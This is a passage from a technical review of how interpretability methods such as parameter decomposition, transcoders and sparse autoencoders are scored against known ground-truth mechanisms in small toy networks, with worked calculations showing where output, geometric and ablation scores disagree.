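$W_\text{in}$ does not have this problem because it reads from the residual stream, which has 1000 dimensions. The 100 input directions are linearly independent there, so for each input there is a direction that responds to it and to none of the others. On the network's possible inputs, $W_\text{in}$ therefore splits exactly into 100 rank-one pieces. This supports the key for $W_\text{in}$, but it also makes recovering that key less impressive, because the split exists whatever the 50 neurons do. A reader of the SPD paper objected online that SPD had merely found the input basis for $W_\text{in}$ and revealed nothing about $W_\text{out}$.

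One of SPD's authors replied that a network with a residual stream often can't do better than using its output matrix as one global transformation, because reading out each circuit separately adds a lot of noise for little benefit. The same author admitted assuming the opposite in earlier theoretical work.

When the penalty on causal importance is too large, SPD also splits $W_\text{out}$ roughly by function, much as APD did. The high output error at that setting is a good reason to reject the result. This evidence is more useful than the agreement with a revised list of true mechanisms, because a rise in error doesn't depend on anyone's view of what those mechanisms are.

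The number of true mechanisms could also be 50, rather than one or 100. Each column of $W_\text{out}$ belongs to one neuron and contributes nothing when ReLU sets that neuron to zero. If enough neurons are zero on each input, it would be reasonable to describe the columns as 50 separate mechanisms. Whether the 50 subcomponents form one mechanism depends on how consistently they are important together. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they always are, but their evidence shows only that many of them are important on inputs with one active feature.

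### What the compressed computation model learned

The expectation of one mechanism per function rested on the assumption that the network computes 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the APD paper, supervised the work.

They started from a side effect of the fixed random matrices. In the notation used earlier, the network's output is

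$$W_U W_E\, x + W_U W_\text{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_\text{in} W_E\, x)$$

and its target is $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. If $W_U W_E$ were exactly the identity matrix, the neurons would only have to supply $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. But the match is only approximate, so the neurons have to supply

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_U W_E$$

The *mixing matrix* $M$ has zeros on its diagonal and small random numbers elsewhere, typically about 0.03 in size. Because of $M$, each input affects what the neurons should produce on all the other outputs. Braun and colleagues did not intend this to be part of the task.

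Bhagat and colleagues removed the residual connection and trained a plain layer of 50 neurons to produce $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$. This let them change $M$. They compared the results with a naive solution in which each neuron computes one function and the network does not compute the other 50 functions. The naive solution has an error of 0.0833 per active input.

Like the original network, the layer beat the naive solution when $M$ was derived from random embeddings. A symmetric matrix of random numbers gave almost exactly the same error. With $M$ set to zero, the layer did not beat the naive solution. Across layers trained separately with mixing matrices of different magnitudes, the error fell almost linearly as $M$ grew from zero, then rose again when $M$ became large.

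Mixing might only have helped the network find a good solution during training. To rule this out, they trained a layer with mixing, then continued training it on the clean task. Its error immediately rose to the naive level or above. They conclude that the network's advantage depends entirely on the mixing matrix.

A short calculation, which is not from the paper and assumes that exactly one input is active at a time, makes the result less surprising. The layer has 50 neurons, so its outputs lie in a space of at most 50 dimensions. Without mixing, the targets point along 100 perpendicular axes, and a 50-dimensional space can capture at most half of their total squared length. An input between −1 and 1 gives an average squared ReLU of 1/6, so the average error is at least 1/12, or 0.0833. The naive solution already achieves this error, so no way of sharing neurons can beat it. Mixing concentrates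 the targets in some directions more than others, so a well-chosen 50-dimensional space can capture more than half. For a symmetric random $M$ with entries of typical size 0.03, the lower limit on the error drops to about 0.055.

The weights fit this explanation. Bhagat and colleagues found that the directions each neuron reads from and writes to lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space where $M$ has positive eigenvalues, which is the space a network should use to benefit from the mixing. They also built an untrained layer by factorising $M$ into two matrices, one with no negative entries. This layer also beat the naive solution, but over a narrower range of mixing sizes and with less sparse weights than the trained network. They say they have not fully worked out how the trained network operates.

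These findings undermine some parts of the answer key for this network more than others. $W_\text{in}$ can still be split exactly by input, and a piece that reads only input 42 is still needed only when input 42 is active. But while that piece was supposed to compute function 42, it also helps produce column 42 of $M$, which is spread over 99 other outputs. A decomposition can therefore score well on $W_\text{in}$ even when its components are mislabeled.

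The network also no longer tests whether a method can separate more computations than there are neurons, which is what Braun and colleagues built it to test. In a footnote to the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues cite Bhagat and colleagues for further discussion of how the network may perform its task, but they keep one mechanism per function as the answer key for $W_\text{in}$. One of the SPD authors later agreed online that the network was a worse testbed than they had hoped.

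In July 2026 other researchers published a version that seems to do what the original was meant to do. They removed the residual connection, which makes $M$ zero, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily, so ignoring half of the functions is no longer a good way to reduce the loss. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each. With squared error, the same network computed half of the functions and ignored the rest, in line with the calculation above.

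They have worked out most of this network's mechanism and plan to test parameter decompositions on it. Its output matrix is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of its input matrix, meaning that it undoes the input matrix as far as possible. This is a far better basis for a list of true mechanisms than the task alone, but it doesn't settle how many mechanisms the output matrix contains, because each function has its own small set of neurons while the pseudoinverse depends on the whole input matrix.

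### Weights that belong to no planted mechanism

Mixing entered the compressed computation model through its fixed matrices. Superposition produces unwanted connections even without them. Olah and colleagues call these *interference weights*.

Multiplying the two matrices in the superposition model gives $W^\top W$, whose entries connect each feature directly to each output. These entries are called *virtual weights* because the network never stores them separately. For the pentagon, they are the 25 dot products between columns given earlier. The five on the diagonal pass each feature to its own output, and the other 20 are interference weights, which the task does not require. When features 1 and 3 are both 1, deleting the virtual weight of −0.809 from feature 3 to output 1 would raise that output from 0 to 0.691, much closer to the target.

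Each planted mechanism $Z^{(c)}$ alone produces only one diagonal entry. The other 20 virtual weights come from pairs of columns, so they belong to no single mechanism on the list.

Olah and colleagues also studied a harder version of the problem, in which they trained a small network to imitate a larger, sparse network of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, passing 128 features through 16 dimensions. The small network's virtual weights are a noisy version of $A$, with many connections that $A$ lacks. Components that sum to the small network's weights must reproduce this noise along with $A$, so even an ideal parameter decomposition would not exactly match $A$, the obvious choice of ground truth.

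Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference that would allow it to be filtered out before scoring. Under the first, interference is the difference between the network's weights and the ideal weights it would have without superposition. Under the second, a virtual weight is real if deleting it raises the training loss. The definitions can conflict. A weight that should be 1 but has shrunk to 0.7 contains −0.3 of interference by the first definition, but it is real by the second because deleting it would raise the loss.

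Size alone isn't enough to tell real weights from interference weights. The two overlap in size in the 128-feature networks, which Olah and colleagues had to set up with some care to reproduce an overlap they had seen in language models. Comparing two training runs helps in simpler cases. In networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Olah and colleagues also tested measures that take less computation, such as a weight's average effect on its target and how often it has any effect. The results looked promising when they judged each measure by how much of the useful loss effect it retained, rather than by how many real weights it found. They ask readers to treat all of this as preliminary.

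Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) extends the work to a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. Multiplying out its matrices gives about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The largest of these on the direct path from the token "IN" to the outputs makes "utions" more likely as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the model's predictions worse.

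The researchers scored weights by *effectiveness* (how much a weight changes the model's predictions) and *helpfulness* (how much the loss rises without it). Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Deleting the least effective 70 percent raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85 percent raised it by 0.1. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but below them helpful and harmful weights were mixed, with no gap in effectiveness to suggest a cutoff. A single weight also typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so its helpfulness is an average that depends on the data.

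For an answer key, the lack of a gap matters more than the percentages. If there is a gradual transition from real weights to interference, a list of true parts needs a cutoff, and different cutoffs give different lists. The columns of $W$ need no cutoff because they include all of the network's weights, including interference. A key like $A$ is cleaner, but it describes the network that the small one was trained to imitate.

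### More than one correct explanation

All sides in these disputes assume that there is one right list of mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could enumerate all candidate explanations. In many cases, several subnetworks reproduced the full network's behaviour, and one subnetwork could have several valid interpretations. Different algorithms also passed tests of causal agreement with the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

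A network small enough to write down shows how this can happen. (The example is an illustration and not one of theirs.) Let $a$ and $b$ be 0 or 1, and let the network compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

The network outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. One account is that the first neuron counts the active inputs and the second subtracts 2 when both are on. Another is that the first neuron detects whether either input is on, the second detects whether both are, and the output means "either but not both". The first neuron's value of 2 when both inputs are on means something different in each account, but both accounts predict the right output for all four input combinations.

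Parameter decomposition is less exposed to this problem than methods that only have to reproduce behaviour, because its components must also sum to the network's weights. This requirement rules out the turned pentagon, for example, but it still allows other alternatives, such as the many acceptable ways to split the inserted identity matrix.

Writing the weights by hand does not solve the problem either. Someone who wrote the small network above would know every weight, but could have chosen the same weights with either account in mind.

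It is also unclear how to divide the weights of the gated trigonometric network. Braun and colleagues list four mechanisms, one per function. But each function is a curve built from ten neurons, and in the usual construction, a neuron contributes only when $x$ is on one side of its own threshold. The network then needs each neuron for only some inputs, so forty mechanisms, one per neuron, would also fit the definition.

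One way to choose is to use the description-length formula introduced earlier for grouping subcomponents. The description lengths below are calculated from that formula and are not published results. They assume that every function has neurons in both layers and that half of its neurons contribute on a typical input.

| Answer key | Mechanisms | Cost per input at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Cost per input at $\alpha = 1$ |
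|---|---|---|---|
| One per neuron | 40 | 5.52 | 7.32 |
| One per function | 4 | 0.52 | 1.60 |
| Whole network | 1 | 0.22 | 2.23 |

The published key has the lowest cost at $\alpha = 1$, but the undivided network has the lowest cost at $\alpha = 0.1$. The crossover is at about $\alpha = 0.39$. Braun and colleagues know exactly which weights serve which function because they wrote the weights by hand, but the claim that there are four mechanisms also depends on the value of $\alpha$, which the weights don't determine.

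## Evidence from networks imitated by a different mechanism

People can agree on what a network computes and still disagree about how to divide its weights. There is less room for dispute when researchers train a second network to imitate one whose mechanism they know, and find that the imitation produces the same outputs by a different mechanism. A good output score then doesn't imply that the mechanism was recovered. Most of these experiments use transcoders, which are trained only to match a layer's output with few active features.

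### A transcoder that memorises a repeated input

Olah tested this on a layer that returns the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two neurons per input do the job exactly:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input is nonzero with a fixed probability, called the density, and nonzero inputs take random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these neurons.

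Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. The layer itself does nothing special with $p$. Its neurons for the first three inputs each return 1, as they would for any input with those values. The transcoder, however, learns an extra feature that recognises $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$. The two routes to the same output are:

$$\text{planted:}\quad y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i) \qquad\qquad \text{learned:}\quad y = p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

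Olah calls the learned feature a *datapoint feature*. Its sensitivity is set by $\lambda$ and its threshold by $b$. For instance, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, it returns 1 on $p$, where $p \cdot x$ is 3, and 0 when only one of the three inputs is active. The transcoder still has ordinary features for those three inputs, but training rotates them so that they no longer respond to $p$.

The routes give different outputs close to $p$. If $x_1$ drops from 1 to 0.9, the layer returns 0.9, 1 and 1 on its first three outputs. The datapoint feature alone, with the values above, returns 0.9 on all three.

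Memorisation requires both a repeated input, $p$, and a penalty that rewards sparse activity. When Olah varied the frequency of $p$ and the strength of the penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product, as a simple calculation would predict. The planted route needs three active features on $p$ and the datapoint feature needs only one, so the transcoder avoids the penalty on two features each time $p$ appears. The average reduction is proportional to the strength of the penalty multiplied by the frequency of $p$. In Olah's main example, the datapoint feature appears even though $p$ makes up only 5 percent of the data.

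To measure memorisation, Olah takes each feature's contribution to the output on $p$, measures its length along the direction of $p$, and subtracts its largest contribution to any one of the three outputs. Negative results count as zero. An ordinary feature that returns (1, 0, 0) scores zero because 0.577 − 1 is negative, while a datapoint feature that returns (1, 1, 1) scores 1.732 − 1, or 0.732. Olah calls the measure crude, and it only works if you already know which input to look for.

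A more general check in the same note compares each transcoder feature's contributions, over a large sample of inputs, with those of the candidate circuits in a library. The library contains both the planted neurons and the datapoint feature, so the check can identify this particular wrong answer as well as the right ones.

An averaged geometric score could easily fail to reveal the problem. Suppose the layer has 100 inputs and therefore 200 planted neurons, and the rotated features have a cosine of 0.8 with the three neurons they should match. If every other match is perfect, MMCS is 0.997, and this average does not include the datapoint feature.

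### Comparing derivatives

The *Jacobian* of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. At $p$, the first three rows and columns are

$$J_{\text{planted}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{learned}} = \lambda\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each output depends only on its own input in the planted layer but equally on all three inputs in the imitation, and no choice of $\lambda$ removes this difference.

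Olah proposes penalising the difference between the two Jacobians during training. Computing the full matrices would take a lot of computation, so the penalty compares what each Jacobian does to a random vector, which is equivalent on average. In the repeated-input example, the penalty removed the datapoint feature. The features for the three inputs in $p$ remained slightly rotated, so the recovery wasn't perfect.

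Derivatives should work here because the Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum over its active neurons, each contributing the outer product of its output weights and input weights. Comparing Jacobians on many inputs is therefore close to comparing weights, but doesn't require deciding which feature corresponds to which neuron.

The penalty still has weaknesses. A transcoder could add features with large weights and strongly negative biases that supply the right derivatives but are barely active. Olah found that a sparsity penalty closer to a plain count of active features helps against this. Superposition is a harder problem. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects its Jacobian to have one large singular value for the feature itself and nine small ones for other things those neurons represent. A good transcoder should leave those nine out, so the match shouldn't be perfect, and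 it is unclear how close it should be.

This makes the figures for real models hard to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a Frobenius cosine of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and of the layer it imitates in Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model. The features whose weights closely match a single neuron reach 0.3 by themselves, while all the other features together reach only about 0.05. Superposition might explain some of the gap between 0.3 and 1. It seems a less plausible explanation for the 0.05, because features that describe real structure in the layer should add something to the match.

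### Imitating layers whose neurons are known

The absolute-value layer is tiny, and its repeated input was included to create a gap between output and mechanism. Similar gaps appear in larger layers where nothing was added to cause them.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories and let only the 8 most active of the 8192 neurons in each MLP layer contribute to the layer's output. They treated the neurons as the ground truth and trained a transcoder on one layer, with as many features as the layer has neurons and the same number active at once, so the transcoder could have copied the layer exactly. Its normalised output error was only 0.01, but its MMCS with the neurons' output vectors was 0.709.

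The paper presents this as a success for transcoders, because a sparse autoencoder did worse on both scores. The result is also far above chance, which is about 0.23 for that many random directions in 256 dimensions. But a reader who saw only the error of 0.01 would expect a value much closer to 1.

Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the difference in architecture as well. They trained students of the same design to reproduce the output of a 10,240-neuron MLP layer from Gemma 3 4B. A student neuron counts as a match if its input and output weights both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same original neuron. The widest student, also with 10,240 neurons, left only 2.3 percent of the output variance unexplained but matched 72.6 percent of the neurons.

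Students with half, a quarter and an eighth as many neurons matched 28.2, 6.3 and 0.9 percent of the original network's neurons. If each student neuron can match only one original neuron, the limits are 50, 25 and 12.5 percent. Each narrower student reached a smaller fraction of its limit, yet the narrowest, with almost no matches, still explained about 85 percent of the variance.

In one case, a neuron in the original layer fires on opening brackets, and no student neuron closely matches it. Instead, several student neurons for other punctuation, including one for the em dash, together reproduce much of its effect by pushing the output in roughly the right direction at the right times.

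### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

Olah notes that the mechanism in an ordinary transcoder can differ only so much from the network's. Each transcoder has to reproduce the network's state after a single layer, so it can compute that step differently but cannot easily skip a step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same numbers in memory after every operation would probably be the same program.

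A *cross-layer transcoder* relaxes this restriction. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers introduced the design so that a feature that several layers build up together would appear once in an explanation instead of once per layer.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested it on a network whose weights they set by hand. The network has four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

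$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, which reads the results of the first:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For example, if $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1, then $e$ and $g$ are both 1, and $i$ is 1. If only one XOR is true, the sum inside the second ReLU is zero and so is $i$. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

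A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs with enough sparsity pressure, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. It used only eight features in the first layer, with about two active per input. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at the same time. The other four activated when an XOR was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

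The transcoder is a lookup table in which the inputs determine $i$ directly, while in the real network they determine $e$ to $h$, which then determine $i$. A pair of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, also reconstructed everything perfectly, but its second layer took $e$ to $h$ as input and became active only when the expression was true, like the planted neuron.

Training might produce the table because it is sparser than the planted circuit, with fewer features active per input on average. This comparison is idealised and assumes that an output of zero needs no active feature. The planted circuit has five neurons. On average one of the first four is active, and the fifth is active on 4 of the 16 inputs, so an average of 1.25 neurons are active per input. A table with a separate feature for each of the 12 inputs that produce a nonzero value requires 12 features, but never has more than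 one active at a time and averages 0.75. The trained transcoder was less sparse than this ideal table, partly because Lange and colleagues standardised the outputs, and some of its features produce the negative values that represent false.

The design of the penalty adds to the incentive, because an active first-layer feature can write to a second layer with little or no extra penalty. Some cross-layer transcoders keep a fixed number of active features, so the extra writing adds no penalty. Others penalise the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes equally strongly to $N$ layers, that length grows with $\sqrt{N}$, whereas the total penalty for $N$ separate features grows with $N$. Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each layer separately but did not test this. Another researcher who tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported little change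 in how activity was distributed across layers.

They acknowledge that their toy network is unusually easy to tabulate. With ten XORs instead of two, the planted circuit would need 21 neurons, but a table of the same kind would need more than a million features. A transcoder for a real language model could learn only partial shortcuts.

Cross-layer transcoders show signs of such shortcuts. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while single-layer transcoders trained together on the same data had about the same number in every layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two published cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature writes to later layers, the less its input weights resemble those of any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Both results are preliminary. The true mechanisms of these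 models aren't known, so some of the apparent shortcuts may be things the models really do.

### Would unfamiliar inputs expose the difference?

The lookup table gives the correct output for all 16 possible inputs made of 1s and −1s. One reader asked Lange and colleagues to try something else, such as values other than 1 and −1, and show that the outputs then differ. This reader thinks an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

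Lange liked the test but did not accept it as a definition. Two programs might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Their outputs would agree on every input, although they work differently. Faithfulness is therefore a stronger claim than agreement on new inputs. Another reader suggested that a single-layer transcoder could be faithful in this task, and Lange disagreed for the same reason. The real circuit has two steps, and the transcoder is meant to show how the network solves the task.

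The Boolean network can illustrate Lange's point better than multiplication does. Here are two one-step circuits, written by hand for illustration and different from the one that training found. In each, $s$ and $t$ run over 1 and −1, which gives four neurons, one for each input that makes the expression true:

$$\text{unit-weight:}\quad i = \sum_{s,t}\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(s(a-b)+t(c-d)-3\bigr)$$

$$\text{half-weight:}\quad i = \sum_{s,t}\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\tfrac12\,[\,s(a-b)+t(c-d)\,]-1\bigr)$$

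Both give the right $i$ on all 16 inputs. When $a$ and $c$ are 0.8 and $b$ and $d$ are −0.8, the planted circuit returns 0.2 and the half-weight circuit returns 0.6, so the reader's test tells them apart. But the unit-weight circuit also returns 0.2. It agrees with the planted circuit on every input with values between −1 and 1, so separating them requires values outside that range. For instance, with $a$ at 3 and the rest at zero, the planted circuit returns 1 and the unit-weight circuit returns 0.

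Whether choosing a non-binary input works depends on which wrong mechanism the transcoder has learned. Derivatives of the final output have the same problem, because they are identical for the planted and unit-weight circuits on the four true inputs.

Changing an intermediate value is more reliable here. If a researcher takes the input where $e$ and $g$ are 1 and deletes $e$ before the second layer reads it, the planted network's answer drops from 1 to 0. The answer stays at 1 in either one-step circuit, because nothing reads $e$. Lange and colleagues recommend breaking the connection between two layers in this way over ablating a neuron by itself. The test also answers part of the reader's objection, since the wrong circuit gives a wrong prediction about an intervention a researcher can perform.

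For the absolute-value layer, the matching intervention is to remove one neuron or feature while the input is $p$. Removing the planted neuron for $x_1$ sets the first output to zero. In the imitation, removing the ordinary feature for $x_1$ has no effect, while removing the datapoint feature sets all three outputs to zero.

| Test | Datapoint feature | Unit-weight circuit | Half-weight circuit |
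|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the training inputs | Low error | No difference | No difference |
| Outputs on other inputs | Differ close to $p$ | Differ only outside −1 to 1 | Differ between −1 and 1 |
| Derivatives of the final output | Differ at $p$ | Same where the answer is true | Half as large where the answer is true |
| Removing a part or an intermediate value | Different effect | Different effect | Different effect |
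| Comparing every part with the planted weights | A feature is left over | No second step | No second step |

The last two tests detect all three imitations, but comparing weights requires a known ground truth. Taking derivatives one layer at a time makes them more sensitive. On the four true inputs, the output of the planted second layer rises with $e$, while a one-step circuit has no second layer.

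### What the sum requirement rules out

Parameter decomposition has much less room to produce a mechanism the network lacks. Bushnaq and colleagues argue in the VPD paper that a transcoder belongs to a different class of functions from the layer it replaces, whereas any combination of parameter components is a set of weights for the original architecture. A datapoint feature needs a neuron that sums $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and applies its own threshold, and the absolute-value layer has no such neuron.

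This protection comes from requiring the pieces of a decomposition to sum to the network's weights. Splitting weights into rank-one pieces isn't enough. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be written as a parameter decomposition, in which each feature's input and output weights form a rank-one piece and the feature's activity determines whether the piece counts as important. If these pieces are trained only to reproduce the output, they can still drift away from the network's weights.

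The sum is not sufficient either, as Braun and colleagues showed with their specialists and remainder. The Boolean network can contain such a specialist, because the half-weight circuit needs only four first-layer neurons and the existing biases. When this circuit is one component and the remainder is the other, the circuit gives the right $i$ on all 16 inputs.

Partial ablation exposes the substitution, because the answer on the four true inputs falls from 1 to 0.5 when the remainder is at half strength. Protection against invented mechanisms therefore requires both the sum and the ablation test, and it depends on how well the search finds harmful ablations.

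A repeated input could still distort how the weights are divided. Let $u_i$ be the column of weights that carries $x_i$ to its pair of neurons in the absolute-value layer. The planted division and an alternative give these neurons the same total input:

$$x_1u_1 + x_2u_2 + x_3u_3 \;=\; x_1(u_1+u_2+u_3) + (x_2-x_1)\,u_2 + (x_3-x_1)\,u_3$$

The planted division and the alternative each have three rank-one subcomponents that sum exactly to the same weights. On $p$, the planted division needs all three subcomponents, while the alternative needs only the first, because its other two contribute exactly zero and ablating them in any way changes nothing. On inputs where $x_1$ is the only active coordinate of the three, however, the alternative needs three subcomponents and the planted division needs one.

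If $p$ is common enough, the alternative wins. Bushnaq and colleagues ask in the SPD paper for as few components as possible on each input in the training data, so the contents of that data affect which division is best. When $p$ makes up 5 percent of inputs, SPD's penalty on causal importance favours the alternative if $x_1$ is active on less than about 5.5 percent of the others. (This is a calculation for the first weight matrix only, and training might not find the alternative.)

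This failure is milder than the transcoder's, because the alternative doesn't add a detector for $p$ to the network and its components still run through the layer's own neurons. But the alternative groups three unrelated inputs because they happened to occur together in the data, and it passes the sum requirement and every ablation test. Comparing it with the planted columns would reveal the error, since the best match for $u_1$ has a cosine of only 0.577.

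## Studies that compute several scores on the same decomposition

The regrouped columns of the absolute-value layer pass the sum requirement and every ablation test but fail a comparison of directions. Other decompositions fail different tests. The pentagon network is small enough for all the main scores to be worked out by hand, and the table gives them for four decompositions:

| Decomposition | MMCS | ML2R | Whole-matrix cosine | Components | Ablation error |
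|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five planted mechanisms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| The whole network as one component | 1 | 1 | 0.447 | 1 | 0 |
| Two half-size copies of each mechanism | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 0 or 0.095 |
| 20 random rank-one components | 0.979 | 0.375 | 0.61 | 20 | 0.085 |

These are calculations, not published results. The whole-matrix cosine is the best Frobenius cosine for each planted mechanism, averaged over the five mechanisms. The ablation error is the mean squared difference from the original output when one feature is switched on at 1 and only the component that aligns best with that feature's column is kept. Each random component has the same overall length as a planted mechanism but spreads it over five columns, so the random components have a low ML2R.

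The half-size copies have two ablation errors because the result depends on how many components the method may keep. The output is correct if the method keeps both copies of the active mechanism. If it keeps only one, the signal passes through a half-size column twice, which reduces it to a quarter of its full size, and the bias then removes it.

MMCS hardly distinguishes the four rows. Its lowest value is 0.979, for random components that reproduce almost none of the output. Their ablation error is 0.085, close to the 0.095 that deleting the entire network would give.

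ML2R and the whole-matrix cosine differ on the second and third rows, in opposite directions. ML2R uses only one column, so it misses the merge, and the cosine doesn't depend on length, so it misses the duplication. Of these four decompositions, only the planted mechanisms score 1 on both.

The ablation error is zero for both the planted mechanisms and the undivided network, which has no other components to delete. When features 1 and 3 are both on, the undivided network even has the lower error, as shown earlier. Only the correct row has the right component count here, although a decomposition that merges two mechanisms and duplicates another can also have the right count.

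The three wrong rows are extreme cases, chosen because they make the scores disagree. The scores might agree much better on the decompositions that training produces, but checking this requires scoring many of them.

### The evidence for parameter decompositions

No published study seems to compute geometric, counting and ablation scores for many parameter decompositions and correlate them. The published numbers are not enough to estimate these correlations, because the six MMCS values for APD and SPD all lie between 0.996 and 1.000 and so hardly vary.

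The scores also tend to come from different networks. Braun and colleagues report MMCS and ML2R for the superposition model, but ran their half-removal experiment on the compressed computation model. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues note that no earlier application of SPD had measured output error under ablations chosen to do the most damage. So SPD's near-perfect geometric scores were reported without a matching worst-case ablation score.

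The closest study to a direct comparison covers one small network and uses a different method. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) introduce L3D, which decomposes gradients instead of weights. For each input, L3D measures the distance between the network's output and its output on another, randomly chosen input, then calculates the gradient of this distance with respect to the weights. Training looks for a small set of directions in weight space such that a few of them can reconstruct the gradient for any pair of inputs.

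L3D was set to decompose a superposition model with five features and two hidden dimensions into five rank-one parts. Each part corresponded to one feature, and its direction was almost exactly parallel to that feature's column. However, the reconstructed gradients had an error of 19 percent.

They also moved the network's weights along one part's direction and recorded how the outputs changed on 1000 inputs. Moving the weights along the first part's direction mainly affected inputs where that part's feature was active, with a small effect on inputs whose features interfere with it. Moving them far enough switched the feature's computation off completely.

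The geometry and intervention results therefore agree, but the reconstruction error looks poor. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to interference between features that are active together. They expected it to shrink in networks with more dimensions, and it was lower in their next model, which was larger. Good reconstruction scores can accompany wrong parts, and if Chrisman and colleagues are right, mediocre scores can also accompany correct ones.

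This comparison is informal because the geometric match comes from a drawing rather than a reported cosine. The number of parts doesn't test the method either, since it was set to five in advance. MMCS and ML2R would need changes before they could be applied, because L3D gives every part a length of one and is as likely to return a direction as its reverse.

### Reconstruction and recovery on synthetic activations

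Most of the measured evidence comes from sparse autoencoders trained on synthetic activations. Researchers choose a list of directions, called features, and generate each activation vector by adding a few of them. They compare the autoencoder's learned directions with the list.

These experiments have planted features but no planted mechanisms. No network computes anything with the features, so there are no weights for the parts to sum to, and an ablation can test only the autoencoder or a classifier that reads from it. The experiments show how scores behave when the ground truth is a list of directions. For parameter decompositions, they are more useful for identifying possible problems with the scores than for making quantitative estimates.

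Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3200 random features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. They gave every autoencoder the correct number of learned directions and the correct target for how many should be active, so a perfect answer was within reach. They then compared four architectures:

- *TopK* keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations on each input.
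- *BatchTopK* keeps the same number on average over a batch.
- *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each direction.
- *Matryoshka* trains nested dictionaries, in which the smaller ones must also reconstruct the data by themselves.

The reconstruction score is *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. Recovery is assessed feature by feature, using the best-match cosines that MMCS averages.

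In the first version, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3200 features had a match with a cosine above 0.8. This threshold is fair because the best of 3200 random directions in 100 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.35. But TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit on activity makes it harder for training to find other ways of representing the data.

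In the second version, some features were far more common than others, as in real models. All four autoencoder architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered between 7 and 9 percent. Nearly all the features those three recovered were among the most common.

Part of the reason is that reconstruction weights a feature by how often it appears, while recovery counts each feature once. The activation probabilities in this version are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 3 in a million to about 6 percent, which implies that the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature activity. An autoencoder can therefore ignore the rarest features and still reconstruct its input almost as well.

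Frequency can't fully explain the difference in recovery. If the 43 percent of features that TopK recovered are the most common ones, they account for almost 99 percent of the activity, yet TopK explained no more variance than the other three architectures. Those three must be explaining some of the variance with directions that match no planted feature. They also did even worse at recovery in the first version, where all features were equally common.

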